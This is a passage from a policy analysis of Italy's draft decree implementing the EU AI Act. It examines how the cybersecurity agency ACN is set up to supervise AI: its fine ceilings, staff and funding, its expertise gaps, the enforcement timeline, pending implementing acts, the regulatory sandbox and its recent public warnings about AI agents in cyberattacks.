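The objection to Italy's lower maximums is that a large company can treat a small fine as a cost of doing business. A retailer with a turnover of €10 billion that used a high-risk hiring system without human oversight could be fined up to €50 million under the draft, compared with €300 million under the EU ceiling. Under cybersecurity law, the fixed maximum for an essential entity is at least ten times the draft's figure for deployers, and the maximum percentage of turnover is at least four times as high.

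The argument from proportionality is that deployers buy systems they did not design and often cannot examine in detail, and that many are ordinary employers with no expertise in AI. Besides a fine from ACN, misusing a hiring system can bring fines under data protection law of up to €20 million or 4% of turnover, and an order to withdraw a system can cost more than a fine. Ferrari, who advises companies, thinks the amounts matter less to them than being able to prove, with logs, tests and records of human oversight, that they control their systems.

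This is a good argument for treating small deployers leniently, but they needed the lower maximums least, because the SME rule and the absence of minimum fines already allowed ACN to keep their fines small. The lower maximums matter most to large deployers, which have the money and staff to check what they buy. The government could have kept the EU ceiling for large deployers and still protected small firms.

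## Staff, money and readiness since October 2026

*Relazione tecnica*, the financial report on the June 2026 draft of the decree, explains why the government thought ACN could supervise AI without new funding. The rules on money and implementing acts described here come from the June and July drafts, and the final decree may differ in places.

### Staff and budget

ACN may employ up to 669 people in 2026, more than twice the 300 posts that Decree-Law 82/2021 originally gave it. A Prime Minister's decree set this limit in September 2025, more than eight months before the draft AI decree. The limit does not show how many posts ACN has filled. The financial report reserves none of these posts for AI.

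Decree-Law 82/2021 set ACN's basic state funding at €110 million for 2026 and €122 million a year from 2027, and later laws have added to it. The government did not estimate what AI supervision would cost. It argued that ACN already has offices competent for the work, that the new tasks resemble existing ones, and that the agency's funding and specialist staff have grown steadily since 2021.

An estimate of the workload would strengthen this argument. The government expected ACN's inspection offices to absorb an increase in work, but did not say how many complaints, inspections or system tests it expected. ACN also plans to build up its NIS supervision from January 2027, so it will have to prepare inspectors for both NIS and AI supervision in the same year.

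The government admitted in the same document that AgID is short of staff and money and needs more of both as its tasks grow, but concluded that AgID could take on the new work gradually. It made no such admission about ACN, which has the larger job under the decree.

### Money from fines

Article 25 of the draft decree could give ACN extra money from fines. Companies would pay the fines into the state budget, and the economy ministry would then reassign the money to the budget line that funds ACN. The agency would have to use it first for its tasks under Law 132/2025 and the decree. ACN already gets money back from its cybersecurity fines in a similar way, so the main change is that AI tasks would come first.

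The rule lets fines on companies that broke the law fund supervision, so Parliament does not have to vote new money. But ACN needs inspectors before it can collect its first fine, and a company that appeals may delay payment for years. The government did not forecast the income because nobody has applied these penalties before.

The income could also vary widely. A single maximum fine of €35 million for a prohibited practice would equal almost a third of ACN's basic funding for 2026, while a year of cases against small firms might bring in very little. ACN could reasonably spend this income on equipment or outside experts, but it would be unwise to fund permanent posts with it.

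An agency that benefits from its own fines has a reason to prefer them to corrective orders and public statements, which bring in no money. ACN has wide discretion over the type and size of a penalty. There are some safeguards, since companies can appeal and the money goes to the agency, not to the officials who decide the case. For now, the uncertainty of income from fines is the bigger problem, because ACN has to build its capacity before that money arrives.

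Under Article 10 of the draft, a company whose product breaks the rules must also repay ACN's costs of checking it. This second source of funding is less risky because it gives ACN no reason to set a higher fine, although ACN still receives the money only if it finds a violation.

CONSOB and IVASS have steadier funding because they charge the firms they supervise whether or not those firms break any rules. The government could have proposed a similar levy for AI, but it would have been harder to collect because almost any business can be a deployer and ACN has no complete list of deployers.

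### The skills ACN needs

Article 70(3) of the AI Act requires member states to give their authorities adequate money, staff and infrastructure. Each authority must have enough people "permanently available" with expertise in seven areas. ACN's existing work covers some of these areas much better than others.

| Required expertise | What ACN can draw on |
|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | Its main body of staff |
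| AI technologies | Staff who assess cloud-based AI services for public bodies |
| Data and computing | Technical inspectors, though examining training data is largely new to them |
| Standards and legal requirements | Its experts on UNINFO's AI committee and staff who handle cybersecurity penalties |
| Personal data protection | Mainly cooperation with the Garante |
| Health and safety risks | Mainly the authorities that already check machines, medical devices and other products |
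| Fundamental rights | Little in its cybersecurity work; cooperation with rights authorities |

Cooperation will help with the last three, but it may not satisfy Article 70(3), which requires the expertise to be permanently available to the authority. Member states must review these needs every year and report to the Commission every two years on whether their authorities have adequate resources. The first reports were due in August 2025, and the next are due by 2 August 2027, four months before most high-risk duties begin.

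Cybersecurity experience is not enough to supervise AI, because cases such as discrimination require judgements that are rarely needed when assessing a missing security update. After ACN's technical staff measure how much lower a hiring program scores older people, they still have to decide whether the difference is unlawful. A program that rewards recent training may put older applicants at a disadvantage, and whether an employer can justify this depends on the job, the purpose of the criterion and the alternatives. Someone also has to choose which groups to compare and how large a difference matters.

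*Regolamento (UE) 2026/1744* (Gazzetta ufficiale dell'Unione europea, 2026), the Omnibus regulation, may make the technical part of ACN's work easier. The original AI Act let providers of high-risk systems process sensitive data, such as ethnicity or health, in exceptional cases to detect and correct bias. The amendment extends this permission to deployers and to other AI systems, where strictly necessary and with the same safeguards. Companies will find it harder to argue that data protection law prevented them from checking for bias, and ACN can ask to see their results.

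ACN's incident channels raise a similar difficulty. CSIRT Italia, its incident response team, receives reports of cyberattacks and failures from organisations under the NIS decree. If attackers tampered in 2028 with a program that ranks a hospital's emergency patients, the hospital would report the attack to CSIRT Italia. If patients suffered serious harm, the program's provider would also have to report a serious incident under the AI Act. ACN could compare the two reports and use the same technical staff on both.

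If the program instead ranks patients wrongly because its training data included too few women, CSIRT Italia has no attack to investigate. The provider must still report serious harm, but the investigators need to understand medicine, statistics and discrimination law.

### What ACN can enforce, and when

The Omnibus regulation gave ACN more time to acquire these skills. The EU postponed the high-risk duties partly because technical standards were late and partly because member states, including Italy, were slow to set up their supervision and certification systems.

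| Start date | Duties |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | The original bans in Article 5; staff training in AI |
| 2 August 2026 | Transparency duties, with a transition period for marking content from existing systems |
| 2 December 2026 | Marking of AI-generated content by systems already on the market before 2 August; new ban on sexual deepfakes and child sexual abuse material |
| 2 December 2027 | Duties for high-risk systems in Annex III, such as recruitment programs |
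| 2 August 2028 | Duties for high-risk AI in products covered by Annex I |

ACN can already enforce the duties in the first three rows, but it can fine companies only for conduct since 23 October 2026. The training duty is the weakest of them. Article 99 of the AI Act lists no fine for breaching it. Companies previously had to ensure that employees had sufficient knowledge of AI, but the Omnibus regulation now requires them only to take measures that support that knowledge.

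According to Diritto Bancario (2026), the transition for marking content did not postpone the duty to tell people when they are dealing directly with an AI system. It also did not cover deployers, which must disclose deepfakes and certain AI-generated texts on matters of public interest.

Transparency is probably the easiest field for ACN to start in. An official can open a company's chatbot and check whether it discloses that it is a machine, without entering premises or requesting documents. Checking for the hidden marks in AI-generated images takes more technical work, but it is close to what ACN's specialists already do.

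The new ban on sexual deepfakes is harder to enforce. It applies to providers who design a system to make such material, and to providers whose system people can foreseeably and repeatedly use to make it because reasonable safeguards are missing. Safeguards can include cleaning the training data, training the model to refuse, filtering its output and monitoring misuse. A deployer breaks the ban only by using a system to make the prohibited material, so a photographer who edits landscapes with a poorly protected program does not break it.

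For the second case, ACN has to judge whether a provider's safeguards match the state of the art and whether users can easily get round them. This resembles security testing, so it suits ACN better than most work under the AI Act. But inspectors cannot simply produce child abuse images to test whether a system allows it, so they will probably need to agree safe methods with police and prosecutors. The AI Office normally handles systems built on the provider's own model, so ACN's typical target would be a "nudification" app that runs on another company's model.

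ACN's high-risk workload may also be smaller than the original Act suggested. The Omnibus regulation narrows the definition of a safety component, which decides whether many products count as high-risk. The definition no longer covers AI that only assists users or makes a product more efficient. The Commission can also limit the AI Act's duties for products whose own safety laws offer equivalent protection. Both changes reduce the number of cases in which ACN has to check products jointly with other authorities.

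### The implementing acts

The decree leaves much of the detail to later acts. It is unconfirmed whether the Prime Minister or the agencies had adopted any of the acts below by early December 2026.

| Act required by the draft | Who adopts it |
|---|---|
| Regulation on inspections and supervisory measures | Prime Minister, on ACN's proposal |
| Procedure for complaints to ACN | ACN's director general |
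| Rules for the critical infrastructure register | ACN's director general, in agreement with AgID |
| Method for calculating inspection costs | Prime Minister, on ACN's proposal and jointly with the economy minister |
| Agreements on sharing information | ACN, AgID and the other market surveillance authorities |
| Rules for the test environment and its operating group | Directors general of ACN and AgID, jointly |

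The government's explanatory report, which the Senate printed with the July draft, mentions no deadline for ACN's acts, but it gives professional bodies six months to update their rules on AI training.

The inspection regulation is the most important of these acts. ACN could try to inspect without it, because ACN's powers come from the AI Act and the EU's market surveillance regulation, and the draft also applies Italy's general rules on product checks to ACN where they are compatible. But a company could argue that ACN must wait until the Prime Minister has set out how it may use those powers. ACN's penalty procedure already exists, so for now the agency has a stronger legal position on violations it can prove without an on-site inspection.

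The complaints procedure should be quicker to adopt, since the director general can adopt it alone. ACN does not need the register until December 2027, when the duties for Annex III systems begin. ACN must also coordinate on the register with the Prime Minister's military adviser, who is Italy's contact point for protecting critical organisations.

The agreement with the Garante is more urgent than those with product authorities. Emotion recognition at work, for example, can break both the AI Act and data protection law, and ACN and the Garante can already act on it. Without an agreement, they might both investigate the same employer or each leave the case to the other. The draft requires ACN and AgID to tell the coordination committee when they start negotiating such agreements.

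### The test environment

ACN and AgID must set up a regulatory sandbox, which the draft calls the *Spazio di sperimentazione italiano per l'IA* (Italian test environment for AI). The coordination committee decides which projects have priority and in what order companies enter. An operating group with equal numbers from ACN and AgID runs the tests. Its members receive no extra pay or expenses, and other authorities can attend when a project concerns their field. The group can bring in universities, and the National Research Council can carry out independent technical checks. A bank can use this environment, the existing one for financial technology, or both, depending on what it wants to test.

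According to the Garante Privacy, the draft defines "national authorities for artificial intelligence" as only AgID and ACN. The Garante therefore has no automatic role in running the environment, which explains why it asked in July to join some projects.

The testing environment could give ACN practical experience of AI systems before it has to inspect them, and access to researchers it could not easily hire. But under Article 57 of the AI Act, authorities cannot fine a participant for breaking the Act during the tests if the participant follows the agreed plan and the authorities' guidance in good faith. Authorities must also take a project's final report into account when they later assess whether the system complies. Poor advice from an overstretched group could therefore make it harder for ACN to enforce the Act.

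The AI Act originally required each country to have a working sandbox by 2 August 2026. Italy's decree was still a draft on that date. The Omnibus regulation moved the deadline to 2027 (December, according to Diritto Bancario).

### ACN's activity since October

In late November and early December 2026, ACN spoke publicly about AI several times, mainly as a cybersecurity agency. On 24 November, CSIRT Italia warned that AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, could break into many systems within hours, according to Italpress' *L'ACN lancia l'allarme* (2026). TGCOM24's *Cybersicurezza, Acn indica come proteggere aziende e infrastrutture* (2026) reports that ACN also wrote a guide on how companies can protect themselves from such agents.

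A day later, ACN's director, Andrea Quacivi, urged senior managers in companies and public bodies to replace outdated technology without delay. Sky TG24's *Attacchi hacker in Italia, trovate tracce d'azione di agenti AI* (2026) reported the appeal and the discovery by investigators of traces of AI agents in cyberattacks in Italy. Bruno Frattasi was director when ACN published its report on 2025, so the agency has changed leaders in the year its AI powers began.

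In a note on 5 December, quoted in Il Sole 24 Ore Radiocor's *Cybersicurezza*, ACN warned that AI's rapid progress in mathematics and codebreaking raises doubts about how long current encryption will remain safe. It advised organisations to start replacing their encryption algorithms now, beginning with the most critical systems.

This work is useful, but it doesn't help an employer determine whether its software amounts to banned emotion recognition, or a provider determine whether its recruitment program will be high-risk. ACN can issue guidelines on such questions under the draft. It must also publish contact details for its role as single point of contact. It is unconfirmed whether ACN has done either, recruited staff for AI supervision, set up a dedicated AI unit, or carried out an inspection or imposed a fine under the AI Act.

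A lack of fines by early December would be weak evidence about ACN's readiness, because the agency had held the power to fine for only six weeks and a first case would normally take longer. Whether ACN has issued guidance on the bans is a fairer early test, because it can do that without opening a case. For high-risk systems, hiring is more urgent. ACN has a year before the Annex III duties begin, and finding and training people who can judge discrimination will take longer than writing a complaints form.
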